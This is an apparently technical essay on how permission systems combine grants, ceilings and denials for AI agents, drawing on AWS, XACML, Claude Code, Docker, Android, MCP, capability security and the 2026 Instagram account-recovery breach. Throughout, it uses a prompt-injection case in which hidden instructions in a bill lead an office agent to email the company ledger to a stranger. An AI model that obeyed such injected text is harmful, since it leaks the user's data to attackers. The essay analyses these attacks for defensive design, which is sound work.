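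SIGIL's manifests, which developers write, state what a skill needs. Shen and colleagues define them as declarations of a skill's "intended capabilities". *SkillGuard* (2026), a research framework that happens to share its name with the CMDC plugin, also has manifests that list what a skill may require, but it keeps them separate from its baseline policies. In Java and in Abadi and Fournet's design, the intersected sets are limits of trust, which the system assigns largely according to where the code came from. SIGIL adopted the same formula but applied it to lists of needs. The company's writing guide needs no tools, and the company trusts its author completely, but under intersection the guide's empty list has the same effect as if nobody trusted it with anything.

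Needs and limits call for different operations. If one job needs a tool for reading mail and another needs one for sending it, doing both jobs takes both tools, so needs add up. If the company doesn't trust one author with outgoing mail, its trust in a second author doesn't change that while both texts are in the context, so limits intersect. Writing Nᵢ for what skill i needs, Lᵢ for the limit on its author, and U for what the user may do, the effective permissions would be:

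E = (N₁ ∪ … ∪ Nₙ) ∩ (L₁ ∩ … ∩ Lₙ) ∩ U

Microsoft's .NET, a platform for running programs, had a similar arrangement before version 4. Policies at several levels limited what a piece of code could do, and Microsoft's *Permission Grants* explains that .NET intersected those limits. The programmer separately declared the minimum permissions the code needed, optional ones it could also use, and refused ones it should never receive. A Microsoft blog post, *requestoptional removes permissions*, gives the code's maximum permissions after these declarations as (minimum ∪ optional) − refused. If the policy didn't cover the minimum, the code didn't run.

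The same post shows that the declarations were easy to get wrong. If a programmer left the optional list blank, .NET treated it as including every permission, but if the programmer listed anything there, .NET refused whatever was missing. In the case described, the policy granted a component full trust, yet .NET blocked some of its calls because its author had filled in the optional list. A skill format that recorded both needs and limits would have to state what a blank field means.

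In the office, separating the two would change the outcome in most cases. Suppose the user may use all three tools and the company sets no limit on skills it wrote itself:

| Skills in the context | Intersection of manifests | Needs added, limits intersected |
|---|---|---|
| Both office skills, written by the company | read_ledger | all three tools |
| The same two, plus the company's writing guide | none | all three tools |
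| An outsider's invoice skill, limited to read_mail and read_ledger, and the company's supplier-update skill | read_ledger | read_mail, read_ledger |
| An outsider's skill that lists all three tools but is limited to read_ledger, and the company's supplier-update skill | read_ledger, send_mail | read_ledger |

In the last row, the outsider gains from padding the manifest if the host intersects manifests, but not if the company sets the limit itself. Authors' lists are unreliable even when the authors mean no harm. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, compared skills' declared behavior with their actual behavior and found that most skills deviate, usually because of careless documentation. A host can reasonably use an author's list to withhold tools that aren't on it, but it shouldn't grant the listed tools just because the author listed them.

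Setting the limits means more work for the company, which has to judge every outside author. The limits also don't stop the original attack. In the first row, the company trusts both skills and the agent has all three tools, so an email from a stranger can still direct it to send out the ledger. The stranger's limit should be empty, but if the host intersected that limit with the others, the agent would lose every tool as soon as it opened a bill.

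## Combining prohibitions, ceilings and conflicting rules

A company that can't take away every tool whenever a bill arrives can still forbid particular actions outright. Most working systems therefore mix three operations. They add up the grants, cut the total down to what every ceiling allows, and remove whatever anyone has prohibited. With grants G, ceilings C and denials D:

E = ((G₁ ∪ … ∪ Gₘ) ∩ C₁ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ) − (D₁ ∪ … ∪ Dₚ)

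In the office, the two skills together grant read_mail, read_ledger and send_mail. Suppose the company's ceiling allows all three, but the company prohibits email to anyone who isn't a known supplier. The agent can then do both jobs, and the host will block the email to the outsider's address if it checks recipients as well as tool names. A dishonest supplier who hid the same instruction in a bill could still get the ledger, because the rule allows email to known suppliers.

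A denial is formally a kind of ceiling, since removing D is the same as intersecting with everything except D. But a ceiling that lists the permitted tools also excludes any tool installed later, while a denial that names only send_mail does not block a second mail tool.

### Grants, boundaries and denials in AWS

AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, applies all three operations to requests from users and programs. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* explains how the main types of policy combine within one account:

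| Policy | What it applies to | Part in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Identity-based | A user or role | Grant |
| Resource-based | A resource, such as a storage bucket | Grant |
| Permissions boundary | A user or role | Ceiling |
| Session policy | One temporary session | Ceiling |
| Organization policies | Whole accounts | Ceiling |

Any of these can also contain denials. AWS (2025) distinguishes an explicit deny, where a statement forbids the action, from an implicit deny, where no statement allows it. AWS first checks every applicable policy for explicit denials, and it denies the request if it finds even one.

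AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives the example of a user, Shirley, whose boundary covers storage, monitoring and virtual machines. Her only identity-based policy lets her create users, which is outside the boundary. She can therefore do nothing, because the boundary doesn't grant any permissions itself.

The formula fails for Nikhil, another user in the same guide. His boundary explicitly denies access to a bucket of logs and doesn't mention the service that stores secrets. If a policy attached to the bucket allows Nikhil to write there, AWS still blocks him. But if a policy attached to a secret allows him to read it, he can, because a resource-based policy that names a user directly overrides the implicit deny in that user's boundary.

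The same happens when a resource-based policy names one particular session of a role. If it names the role itself, the ceilings hold. Writing I for identity-based grants, R for resource-based grants, B for the boundary and S for the session policy, a role session gets one of two results:

- policy names the role: ((I ∪ R) ∩ B ∩ S) − D
- policy names the session: ((I ∩ B ∩ S) ∪ R) − D

In AWS, organization policies cap both the permissions granted to an identity and those granted on a resource. If an administrator relies on a session policy to contain an agent, a grant that someone else attached to a bucket could still give the agent access. An explicit denial is safer for anything the agent must never do.

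Ceilings also limit an account's permissions, meaning what it can do directly, but not its authority, which includes what it can do through other accounts. Zhang, the administrator who creates Nikhil's account, has a boundary that excludes all storage, yet he can create a user who has access to it. AWS notes that whoever gave Zhang this job has in effect trusted him with the storage too.

### What to do when rules disagree

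In AWS the denial always wins. XACML, a policy language from the standards body OASIS, leaves the choice to whoever writes the policy. An XACML rule has a target (the requests it covers), an optional condition, and an effect, either Permit or Deny. If the target or condition doesn't match the request, the rule returns NotApplicable. If something breaks during the check, it returns Indeterminate. A policy groups several rules, a policy set groups several policies, and each names an algorithm for combining the results. The standard has four main ones:

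- Deny-overrides: a single Deny decides the result.
- Permit-overrides: a single Permit decides the result.
- First-applicable: the first entry that returns anything other than NotApplicable decides.
- Only-one-applicable: exactly one policy may cover the request. If two do, the result is Indeterminate, even when they agree. This one works only on whole policies.

The table shows each algorithm's result for two policies, taken in the order listed. "Error" means that a policy failed but could have returned Deny, and "NotApplicable" means that a policy's target doesn't cover the request.

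| The two policies | Deny-overrides | Permit-overrides | First-applicable | Only-one-applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit, Deny | Deny | Permit | Permit | Indeterminate |
| Deny, Permit | Deny | Permit | Deny | Indeterminate |
| Permit, Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit | Indeterminate |
| Permit, NotApplicable | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Error, Permit | Indeterminate | Permit | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |
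| Both NotApplicable | NotApplicable | NotApplicable | NotApplicable | NotApplicable |

The error row applies when, for example, the office's ban on writing to strangers depends on a supplier list and the server with the list is down. Under deny-overrides, XACML tracks what the failed policy might have returned. If it could have returned Deny, a Permit from another policy isn't enough, and the result is Indeterminate. If it could only have returned Permit, the other policy's Permit stands.

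The host then has to act on an answer that is neither Permit nor Deny. XACML describes a deny-biased enforcement program, which refuses a request unless the answer is Permit, and a permit-biased one, which allows it unless the answer is Deny. With a permit-biased host, the office's email goes out to the stranger whenever the supplier list is unavailable. Two algorithms, deny-unless-permit and permit-unless-deny, build the same choice into the policy so that it always returns Permit or Deny.

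OASIS strongly recommends against treating NotApplicable as permission unless the matching is very careful. Many web servers do treat it as permission, so an address written in an unexpected but legal form can get past the rule meant to block it. Claude Code's rules about shell commands have the same weakness, since they match text. OASIS is also wary of negative rules in general. Its example is a policy that lets everyone in an engineering department except secretaries change the source code. If the department merges with one that calls its secretaries "administrative assistants", those people can change the code. The office's second mail tool would get past a ban on send_mail in the same way.

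XACML returns Indeterminate when a check can't be evaluated and, under only-one-applicable, also when two policies both apply. In *A simple and expressive semantic framework for policy composition in access control*, Dantas, Bruns and Huth give a policy four possible answers: grant, deny, conflict and unspecified. Separating conflict from unspecified is useful for an agent host, because a conflict between two skills is worth showing to the user, while the host can apply a default when no rule covers the request.

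### An algebra for policies

A fixed algorithm can't express a prohibition that a particular person may lift. Bonatti, De Capitani di Vimercati and Samarati (2002), in *An algebra for composing access control policies*, offer a way to write such combinations as expressions. They had presented the algebra two years earlier in *A Modular Approach to Composing Access Control Policies* (2000), where a policy is a set of triples (subject, object, action), each standing for one permitted access. The operators include:

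- P₁ + P₂, the union
- P₁ & P₂, the intersection
- P₁ − P₂, everything in P₁ that isn't in P₂
- P^c, the part of P that satisfies a condition c
- o(P₁, P₂, P₃) = (P₁ − P₃) + (P₂ & P₃), which replaces part of one policy with part of another

One of their examples concerns university laboratories. A student needs permission from both the tutors and the department. Blacklisted students may not use the machines unless the provost explicitly permits it. Write A for Tutors & Department, and A^b for the part of A that concerns blacklisted students. The policy is then:

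o(A, Provost, A^b) = (A − A^b) + (Provost & A^b)

The first half of the sum includes students with both permissions and a clean record. A blacklisted student with both permissions is excluded from the first half and included in the second only if the provost agrees. If the tutors never gave permission, the student isn't in A, so the provost's agreement can't grant access.

The order of operations in the algebra also matters. (A − D) + B is not the same as (A + B) − D, because in the first expression B can put back what D took out. Bonatti and colleagues prove that a hospital department's denials hold in their example, but the proof depends on the other departments' grants covering different records. They add that people often confuse a denial that makes an exception to one policy's grants with a denial that prohibits everyone. This confusion also occurs in skills.

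### Ask rules in Claude Code and Docker

Agent hosts can allow an action, deny it, or ask the user. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* says Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask, then allow, and applies the first match. Docker's *Permissions* gives Docker Agent's order as deny, allow, ask.

Suppose a developer allows all git commands but adds an ask rule for the one that publishes changes. The publishing command matches both rules. Claude Code asks the user, and Docker Agent runs the command. Now suppose the developer sets an ask rule for all git commands and an allow rule for the one that shows the current status. Docker Agent runs the status command without asking, while Claude Code asks every time, so the allow rule has no effect. The order in which each product checks rules supports only one of these two kinds of exception, so a developer who copies rules from one product to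 the other may lose a safeguard without any error message.

Docker Agent merges the user's own rules with those in the agent's configuration file before checking them. A deny rule from either source blocks the call. But allow rules take precedence over ask rules, so an allow rule written by the agent's author can let a call run without asking the user, even if the user wrote a rule requiring it. Users who want protection from other people's configurations therefore have to write deny rules.

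The two hosts also differ in whether the user's chosen mode can override an ask rule. In Claude Code, an ask rule still produces a prompt in the mode that skips nearly all permission prompts, according to Anthropic, and it becomes a denial in a mode that never prompts. In Docker Agent, any mode except the strictest overrides an ask rule in a configuration file, and the strictest mode asks about everything anyway. Only an ask rule set during the session always produces a prompt.

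If no rule matches, neither host has a single default. The outcome depends on the session's mode:

| What happens to a call that matches no rule | Claude Code mode | Docker Agent mode |
|---|---|---|
| The user has to approve every call | – | strict |
| Read-only calls run, others need approval | default | balanced, or no mode chosen |
| Read-only calls run, the host blocks others | dontAsk | restricted |
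| All or nearly all calls run | bypassPermissions | autonomous |

Claude Code has other modes, including one in which a second model reviews actions such as shell commands. In XACML's terms, the modes in the last row treat NotApplicable as Permit. When no rule covers an action, the same product can therefore allow it, deny it or ask the user, depending on the mode.

Claude Code also matches allow rules more strictly than deny rules. When a file is a link to another file, an allow rule applies only if both the link and its target match, but a deny rule applies if either does. A link inside a permitted folder therefore can't expose a forbidden file to Claude's own file tools.

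### "Never send email"

Most prohibitions in skills and personas are plain sentences that rarely make their scope clear. Suppose the office agent has two personas. The bookkeeper checks bills, and its text includes the line "Never send email". The supplier contact tells suppliers when to expect payment. The host has attached the invoice skill's permissions (set B) to the bookkeeper and the supplier-update skill's permissions (set S) to the supplier contact. Let M be {send_mail}.

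The line could be an exception, meaning that the bookkeeper's procedure doesn't include sending email, or a prohibition that stops the whole agent from sending email while the bookkeeper's text is loaded.

| | Binds the bookkeeper's procedure | Binds the whole agent |
|---|---|---|
| Effective permissions | (B − M) ∪ S = all three tools | (B ∪ S) − M = read_mail, read_ledger |
| Telling a supplier about a payment | Possible | Impossible |
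| Hostile bill that asks for the ledger | The ledger can leak | The ledger stays inside |

Someone who wrote the line to describe a division of labor would be surprised that it disabled a colleague's persona. If they wrote it as a precaution because bills come from strangers, they would be more alarmed that it has no effect in the first column.

A host can't enforce the narrower reading while both personas share one context, because it can't trace a call to send_mail to the persona whose work led to it. It can do so by running the bookkeeper as a sub-agent whose tool list leaves out send_mail. A deny rule is enough to enforce the broader reading.

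Without either, the sentence is only advice and the model chooses how to interpret it. An author can at least remove the ambiguity by stating the scope and the reason, as in "While any text from a bill is in the conversation, send no email to anyone". Since loaded text usually stays for the rest of the conversation, a ban that holds "while this persona is loaded" may last much longer than its author expected.

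### Reconciling skills before the agent runs

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillFusion*, try to settle such questions by using language models to merge several skills into one before an agent loads them. Their program first splits each skill into single instructions and labels each with a type (such as tool use or style) and a scope (when it applies). It then compares instructions from different skills, mainly those with the same type and overlapping scopes. A classifier model labels each pair, and a second model rechecks the low-confidence labels.

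The program treats each kind of clash differently:

- A hard conflict is two instructions that demand incompatible actions at the same point. The program sends each to its own situation, or sets a priority if it can't separate the situations.
- A soft conflict is a tension between preferences, such as concise code and extensive comments. The program writes one instruction that satisfies both, and falls back on the hard-conflict method if it can't.
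- Redundancy is repetition. The program keeps the more specific version.

Huang and colleagues measured the harm from unresolved clashes by giving a model 164 small programming tasks, 20 times over. With one skill, the model solved 82.3% of them. Success fell to 77.6% with soft conflicts, 75.8% with redundancy, 71.6% with hard conflicts and 63.1% with all three. The harm grew with the number of instructions. When four skills had 20 instructions in total, the model solved 70.6% of tasks with the skills unmerged and 82.5% with them merged into one. At 140 instructions, it solved 27.9% and 70.8%, respectively.

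On larger tests of spreadsheet work, web browsing and software repair, the merged skill scored 4.8, 4.0 and 3.8 percentage points higher than a simpler method in which a model rewrites, critiques and revises the combined text. The gains look steady across repeated runs, but each test used only one set of five skills, so the gains may not carry over to other sets. In software repair, picking the best single skill for each task with hindsight still did better than merging.

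These results support reconciling instructions, but not relying on the merged skill for safety. In an audit against human labels, SkillFusion missed 10 of 60 incompatible pairs and wrongly flagged nine of 240 compatible ones. Missing one conflict in six may be tolerable for coding style, but not for a rule that keeps the ledger private. The effect of "Never send email" depends on the scope that the first model assigns to it. If the model limits the rule to bookkeeping, that narrow reading will appear in the merged skill as settled. Comparing every possible pair cut missed conflicts from 10 to five but raised false alarms from nine to 24. In a separate check, it also reduced the share of source instructions kept in the merged skill from 90% to 72%. Huang and colleagues advise keeping independent permission checks, sandboxes and human approval for consequential actions.

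### When one skill can disable another

Deny-overrides is the easiest conflict rule to rely on, because a denial holds no matter which other skills the user loads or in what order. Under permit-overrides, a company that wanted to keep email within the company would have to check every skill for a line that permits sending it outside.

The drawback is that any loaded skill can switch off another skill's tools. In Claude Code, if the invoice skill removed send_mail, the supplier-update skill couldn't email anyone until the user's next message, and its author could do nothing about it. A careless author might ban a tool just because their own skill doesn't use it, and a malicious one might ban the tool that another skill needs to report a problem.

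Lost work usually does less harm than a leaked ledger, and the user is more likely to notice it. That favors denials as the default, but authors need not all have the same power to issue them. Bonatti and colleagues' scoping operator suggests letting each author prohibit only actions within their own area. That restriction is too strict here, because the invoice skill's ban on email is useful precisely when it applies outside the invoice skill.

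Their overriding operator fits better. Let A be everything that the grants and ceilings allow, K the prohibitions set by the company or the user, and F those set by skills. U is what the user approves when asked. Then:

E = ((A − F) ∪ (A ∩ F ∩ U)) − K

The company's prohibitions are final, as in AWS. A skill's prohibition suspends the tool for the whole agent, but the user can lift it for a particular call, much as the provost can for a blacklisted student. A careless prohibition then means the agent has to ask the user, but it doesn't stop the job. In an unattended run nobody can answer, so the prohibition stands.

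Claude Code's order can already express this if the host enters K as deny rules and F as ask rules, because an ask rule there overrides any allow rule. In Docker Agent, any matching allow rule would override the same ask rules if they were in a configuration file, so the host would have to set them for the session instead.

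## The confused deputy problem

An ask rule can show the user an outgoing email, but the host still can't determine whether the email would serve the user or a stranger whose bill the agent has read. Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks a permission tricks the program into using its own. The problem is decades older than AI agents, and in the original case no way of combining two sets of permissions would have given the right result.

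### Hardy's compiler

Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), tells what he calls a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers there could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute. The trouble built up in steps:

1. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX. Tymshare wanted it to record which language features people used, in a file there called STAT.
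2. To make this possible, staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.
3. The compiler also ran with the permissions of whichever customer had started it. The customer could name a file to receive debugging output, and the compiler would write it there.
4. SYSX also held Tymshare's billing records, in a file called BILL. One customer gave that name as the destination for the debugging output.
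5. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which found that the license covered the file and allowed the write. The billing records were gone.

The customer had no permission to write to BILL. The compiler did, though only because the license for its statistics covered the whole directory.

Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of permission, which he calls authority. It should have used the license for statistics and the customer's permissions for debugging output. But the compiler had no way to specify which one it was using when it asked to open a file, so the operating system accepted either. The code for writing debugging output was correct when programmers wrote it and became unsafe when staff added the license.

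Write U for the files the customer may write to and L for those the license covers. The two simple rules then give these results:

| Write | In U | In L | Union | Intersection | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging output to the customer's own file | yes | no | allowed | blocked | allow |
| Statistics to STAT | no | yes | allowed | blocked | allow |
| Debugging output to BILL | no | yes | allowed | blocked | block |
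| Debugging output to STAT | no | yes | allowed | blocked | block |

The union of the two sets of permissions lets the compiler do its job, but it also lets the customer destroy the billing records. The intersection is empty, because the license covers only SYSX and the customer may not write to anything there. That protects BILL, but the compiler can no longer record statistics or even write to the customer's own file. A billing program would fail in the same way, since no customer may write to the records it has to update.

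The second and fourth rows are the difficult ones because they have the same program, customer, file and operation, yet only one of the writes is legitimate. Any rule based only on those four things must treat both writes the same way. A prohibition on BILL would fix the third row but not the fourth.

Hardy explains why the obvious fixes don't work. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any name in SYSX, but that directory didn't exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some people had legitimate access to it. It could refuse BILL by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, so someone would have to keep a list and update it with each new one. Changing the operating system's rules also failed, because new allowances made some secure programs insecure and new restrictions broke others.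 By Hardy's last count, the conditions for opening a file contained fourteen logical operators.

Tymshare then let programs "switch hats" by stating which of their two sets of permissions a request relied on. This gets all four rows right, because the operating system checks debugging output against U alone and statistics against L alone. But some applications soon needed more than two hats, and the company also had kinds of permission that didn't involve files. Hardy instead proposed the capability, a reference that both names a file and carries the right to write to it.

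### Permission re-delegation on Android

Smartphones later had the same problem on a larger scale. Each Android app had its own permissions, which the user approved when installing it, and apps could send each other messages. In *Permission Re-Delegation* (2011), Felt, Wang and colleagues studied what happens when an app that has a permission performs a privileged task for an app that lacks it.

The survey covered 872 apps: the 16 that came with Android 2.2, the 756 most popular free ones and the 100 most popular paid ones. An app counted as at risk if it had significant permissions and a background component that any other app could call. By this definition, 320 apps (37%) were at risk. An app at risk isn't necessarily vulnerable, since it may check its callers while it runs, but few seemed to do so. In a random sample of 50 apps with public components, only one used such a check to protect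 a background component.

The researchers looked for actual vulnerabilities by tracing the code of the at-risk system apps from public entry points to protected operations, then building test attacks. They found 15 vulnerabilities in five of the 16 system apps, and they think their tool missed others. In one case, the Settings app switched Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and location tracking on or off when its own buttons sent it a message. It also acted on the same message from any other app, including one with no permission to control them. Several vulnerabilities have since been fixed.

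Their defense, IPC Inspection, applies the intersection rule to messages between apps (IPC stands for inter-process communication). When a requester R sends a message to a deputy D at time t, the system updates D's permissions:

Pₜ(D) = Pₜ₋₁(D) ∩ Pₜ₋₁(R)

If an app without permission to send text messages asks a messaging app to send one, the messaging app loses that permission before it receives the request. The requesting app's permissions stay the same. A prototype blocked every attack the researchers had found.

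The method resembles Abadi and Fournet's history-based control, with two differences. First, code can't restore rights it has lost, because the researchers expected some developers to restore them by reflex whenever an operation failed. Second, an app keeps all its permissions when it receives a reply to its own request.

When an app with few permissions sends a message, the system starts a separate copy of the deputy to handle it, and only that copy loses permissions. Otherwise, the message could stop an app from working properly while the user was in the middle of using it. Some apps, such as a music player, can't run as several copies. They lose permissions until they close, unless their developer has told the system to reject messages from apps with too few permissions.

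### What IPC Inspection costs

The cost falls on apps that cooperate legitimately. Felt and colleagues give three examples of apps that would have to request permissions they never use themselves:

| App | Deputy it relies on | Extra permissions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Beer Cloud, which finds bars serving a given beer | A barcode scanner | Camera |
| Blackmoon File Browser | Gmail, to share files | Internet |
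| ScrobbleDroid, which posts recently played songs | The music player | Four, not all of which the playback service uses |

Of 20 randomly chosen apps, 11 offered services to other apps on purpose, used such services, or both, so their developers might have had to make changes. Intersecting permissions gives developers a reason to request more than the job needs, as it did with Java's Security Manager. The researchers suggest prompting the user to grant the requester the missing permission for one use, but they didn't build the prompt.

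IPC Inspection would not have protected Tymshare's billing records either, because it covers only permissions that users grant, such as access to the camera, and not an app's access to its own files. A compiler on Android could still record its statistics, but if the same app also stored the billing records, a customer could still use the compiler to overwrite them.

### An agent with its own credentials

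An agent can become a confused deputy without any hostile email. Suppose the office agent now serves the whole company and logs in to the ledger with its own account, which can read everything, including salaries. A clerk is allowed to see supplier payments but not salaries. If the ledger checks only the permissions of the agent's account, the clerk can ask the agent for a colleague's salary and get it.

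The usual remedy is to intersect the user's entitlements U with the agent's scope A, the set of things the company lets the agent do for anyone:

E = U ∩ A

This is the IPC Inspection rule with the clerk as requester and the agent as deputy. In the example, suppose the clerk may also send email and change suppliers' bank details, while the agent's scope includes email but not bank details:

| What the agent is about to do | In U | In A | Result |
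|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a supplier payment for the clerk | yes | yes | allowed |
| Look up a colleague's salary for the clerk | no | yes | blocked |
| Change a supplier's bank details for the clerk | yes | no | blocked |
| Email the payment records to a stranger, because a bill contained hidden instructions | yes | yes | allowed |

The first three results are right, but the fourth is wrong. The check passes because the clerk is entitled to read the payments and send email, and the agent's scope includes both. It uses the clerk's permissions because the session is the clerk's, but the principal behind this call is the stranger who wrote the bill, who has no permissions.

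The host could include the stranger's entitlements in the intersection, but the stranger has none, so the agent would lose every tool as soon as it opened a bill. The limits on skill authors have the same problem.

Felt and colleagues knew of a similar gap, in which an app with many permissions may request information from an app with few and receive a malicious value that makes it do something harmful. They did not defend against this attack because blocking it would have broken ordinary apps. Beer Cloud, for instance, gets a barcode from a scanner that has no location permission, and then has to send the user's location to its server. They also considered such attacks uncommon, which was reasonable for programs that treat a barcode as a number. Prompt injection against an agent normally takes this form, since the agent opens the email itself and receives the hostile text in reply.

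Having an agent switch between roles wouldn't solve the confused deputy problem. Tymshare's compiler wrote statistics in one part of its code and debugging output in another, so a programmer could label each write. But an agent's tool calls all come from one model reading one body of text. If the model had to label each call as coming from the clerk's request or from the bill, the instructions hidden in the bill could influence the label too.

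The intersection limits the damage. An attacker who sends a hostile bill can't extract salaries through the clerk's session, but could through the finance director's. People with wide entitlements therefore take the greatest risk when they let an agent read outside mail under their own name. Narrowing the scope of each request would also help. If the clerk asks only for a bill to be checked, A can leave out email, but a request to check the bill and reply to the supplier needs access to both the bill and email.

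### The Model Context Protocol's rules

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside tools. An MCP server is a program that offers the tools, and the agent's host connects to it through an MCP client. The July 2026 revision is the fifth, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). WorkOS (2026), a login software vendor, still described that revision as current in September.

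MCP's authorization rules, which are optional for servers, build on OAuth, a standard that lets a program use someone's account without their password. The program receives an access token, a credential with scopes (what it allows) and an audience (the service it is for).

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) uses the term "confused deputy problem" for one specific weakness. Some MCP servers are proxies that connect many client programs to one outside service, such as an online accounting system. The accounting system may use a single fixed identity for the proxy. Once a user has approved that identity, the system may store the approval in the user's browser and skip the approval step next time. An attacker can register a client with the same proxy and send the user a link. If the user follows it, the accounting system accepts the approval the user gave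 while connecting a different client, and the attacker's client gains access as the user.

The specification therefore requires a proxy with a fixed identity to get the user's consent for each newly registered client before the proxy contacts the outside service. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* adds that the proxy must record which clients each user has approved. The proxy's consent page must show the client's name, the scopes requested and the address that will receive the tokens.

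The rules on token passthrough deal with servers that accept or forward tokens meant for someone else:

- A client must name the service it wants a token for.
- A server must reject any token that wasn't issued for that server.
- A server that calls another service must use a separate token from that service's own authorization system. It must not forward the one it received from the client.

If a server forwarded the client's token, the next service might trust the request as though the server had checked it, and its logs could attribute the request to the wrong program. An attacker who broke into one service could also reuse its tokens at others. Using separate tokens keeps the permissions a server receives from its client apart from those it uses elsewhere, a separation Tymshare's compiler had no way to make. WorkOS notes that the first of these requirements dates from June 2025 and that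 both it and the audience check are "still widely omitted".

Using a separate token doesn't determine whose permissions it carries. If the token represents the server's own broad account and the server doesn't check what the user is allowed to see, the clerk can get the salaries again. One solution is an on-behalf-of exchange, in which the server trades the user's token for a new one that still identifies the user. In May 2026, before the current revision, tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026) pointed to an open request for MCP to support this explicitly and said that companies were improvising.

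None of these rules protects against injected text. If a bill contains hostile instructions to send an email and the clerk's agent follows them, the call still satisfies the rules, because the token has the right audience, the clerk has approved the client, and the scopes cover the call.

MCP also applies the union rule to token scopes, which makes injection more dangerous. *Security Best Practices* recommends that a client start with a few low-risk scopes and request more when a task needs them. But each new request should include the scopes the client asked for before, so that it doesn't lose permissions it already had. If one server offers both the ledger and the mail tools, an agent that needed the ledger in the morning and email in the afternoon can end the day with a token for both. If the server doesn't specify any scopes at the start, the client requests every scope the server lists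 and leaves the decision to the authorization system and the user.

### Meta's account-recovery assistant

In 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts through an AI support assistant that Meta had built for people locked out of their accounts. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the attackers asked the assistant to use an email address of their own and it complied, so they didn't need to hide any instructions.

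Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, confirms that a person could ask the assistant to email a password-reset link and that the system failed to check whether the address belonged to the account. It therefore sent links to strangers, who could reset the password and log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication. The stolen accounts included the dormant Obama White House page and the retailer Sephora's page, according to a Reuters analysis in the Miami Herald, *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*.

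Meta reported that the breach affected 20,225 people. According to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the breach began on 17 April and Meta discovered it on 31 May. Isaac and Tan (2026), in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, give a higher figure and say that hackers found the bug in March. In its letter, Meta counts only people without two-factor authentication whose accounts an intruder had probably entered, which may explain part of the difference.

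SecurityWeek's *Meta AI Hands Over High Profile Instagram Accounts to Hackers* calls this a classic confused deputy and blames a logic flaw in the assistant. Meta says the assistant "worked properly and functioned as intended" and puts the bug in a separate piece of code. The label fits either way, since the recovery system had the power to reset other people's passwords and used it for strangers who had no right to do so. But the fix depends on where the bug was. If Meta is right, making the model harder to persuade would not have fixed it, because even a routine request with the wrong address would have produced a link.

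Intersecting the user's entitlements with the agent's scope wouldn't work here. Someone locked out of an account can't yet prove any entitlement to it, so U is empty and the assistant could help nobody. An account-recovery tool needs permissions that the person asking lacks, just as Tymshare's compiler needed to write statistics that its customers couldn't. What the host can do is check how the inputs relate to each other. For account x and email address e:

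allow send_reset(x, e) only if e is already on file for x

Meta switched the assistant off, cancelled the outstanding reset links and said it would add this check before relaunching the tool. A rule that only allows or denies send_reset can't express the check, because the permission depends on the account and address in the call.

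## Capability security, which ties permission to a reference instead of a role

The office agent's send_mail permission lets it write to any address, but the user only wants it to write to the supplier whose bill it is checking. In a capability system, the agent would instead hold a capability for that supplier's address. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names an object and carries the right to use it. Without a capability for a stranger's address, the agent couldn't write to the stranger, even if the bill contained instructions to do so.

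### From capability lists to objects

Shapiro (2004), in *Thinking About Capabilities*, credits the term "capability" to Dennis and Van Horn, who in 1966 were working out how programs belonging to many people could share one computer. In their design, the system keeps a list of capabilities for each computation. Each entry points to an object, such as a segment of memory, and records what the computation may do with it. A program refers to an object by its position in the list, so it cannot refer to an object that isn't there.

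An ordinary file system instead stores a list with each file of who may use it. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that the two designs differ in more than whether they sort the same information by program or by file. When the list is stored with the file, a program first names the file and the system then looks up whether the program may use it, so the name and the permission come from different places. With capabilities, the program names the file and presents its permission in a single act.

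Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, illustrates the difference with two Unix commands that can copy a file. The user gives `cp` two file names, and `cp` opens the files itself. Since the user might type any name, `cp` needs permission to use all the user's files. With `cat`, the command shell opens the two files and passes them to `cat`, so `cat` needs no other access to the file system. In practice, Unix runs both commands with all the user's permissions, so `cat` is no safer than `cp` even though it needs less access.

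The object-capability model extends this idea to a whole system. Programs, files and devices are all objects, and one object can affect another only by sending a message along a reference it holds. Miller lists four ways for an object to come to hold a reference:

- **Initial conditions:** it holds the reference when the system starts. The office host might start with a reference to the company's mail service.
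- **Parenthood:** it creates the other object, and at first holds the only reference to it. The host might create an object that can write to just one supplier.
- **Endowment:** its creator gives it the reference at birth. The host might start a sub-agent that already holds the reference to the supplier object.
- **Introduction:** a third object that holds references to both sends it one in a message. The main agent might send the sub-agent a reference to a bill.

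A sub-agent can get a reference only in these four ways, so if no chain of references connects it to the mail service, nothing it reads or writes can create one.

This guarantee fails if a capability is just a secret string that anyone can copy. A model with such strings in its context could leak them in an email. Miller and colleagues note that nearly all capability systems keep references separate from ordinary data. An agent's host can do the same by keeping the real references in its own table and showing the model only labels such as "supplier 1".

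### The compiler with an output-file capability

Tymshare's compiler destroyed the billing records because a customer gave it the file's name and the compiler's license allowed it to write to that file. In a capability system, the customer passes the compiler a reference to the output file instead of a name, and the compiler has its own reference to the statistics file, STAT.

| Write | Reference the compiler uses | Result |
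|---|---|---|
| Debugging output to the customer's own file | The one the customer passed | Works |
| Statistics to STAT | Its own | Works |
| Debugging output to BILL | None, as the customer has none to pass | Can't happen |
| Debugging output to STAT | None, as the customer has none to pass | Can't happen |

All four results are right. The union gives the second and fourth rows the same result, and so does the intersection, but the reference separates them because it also records whose permission the compiler is using.

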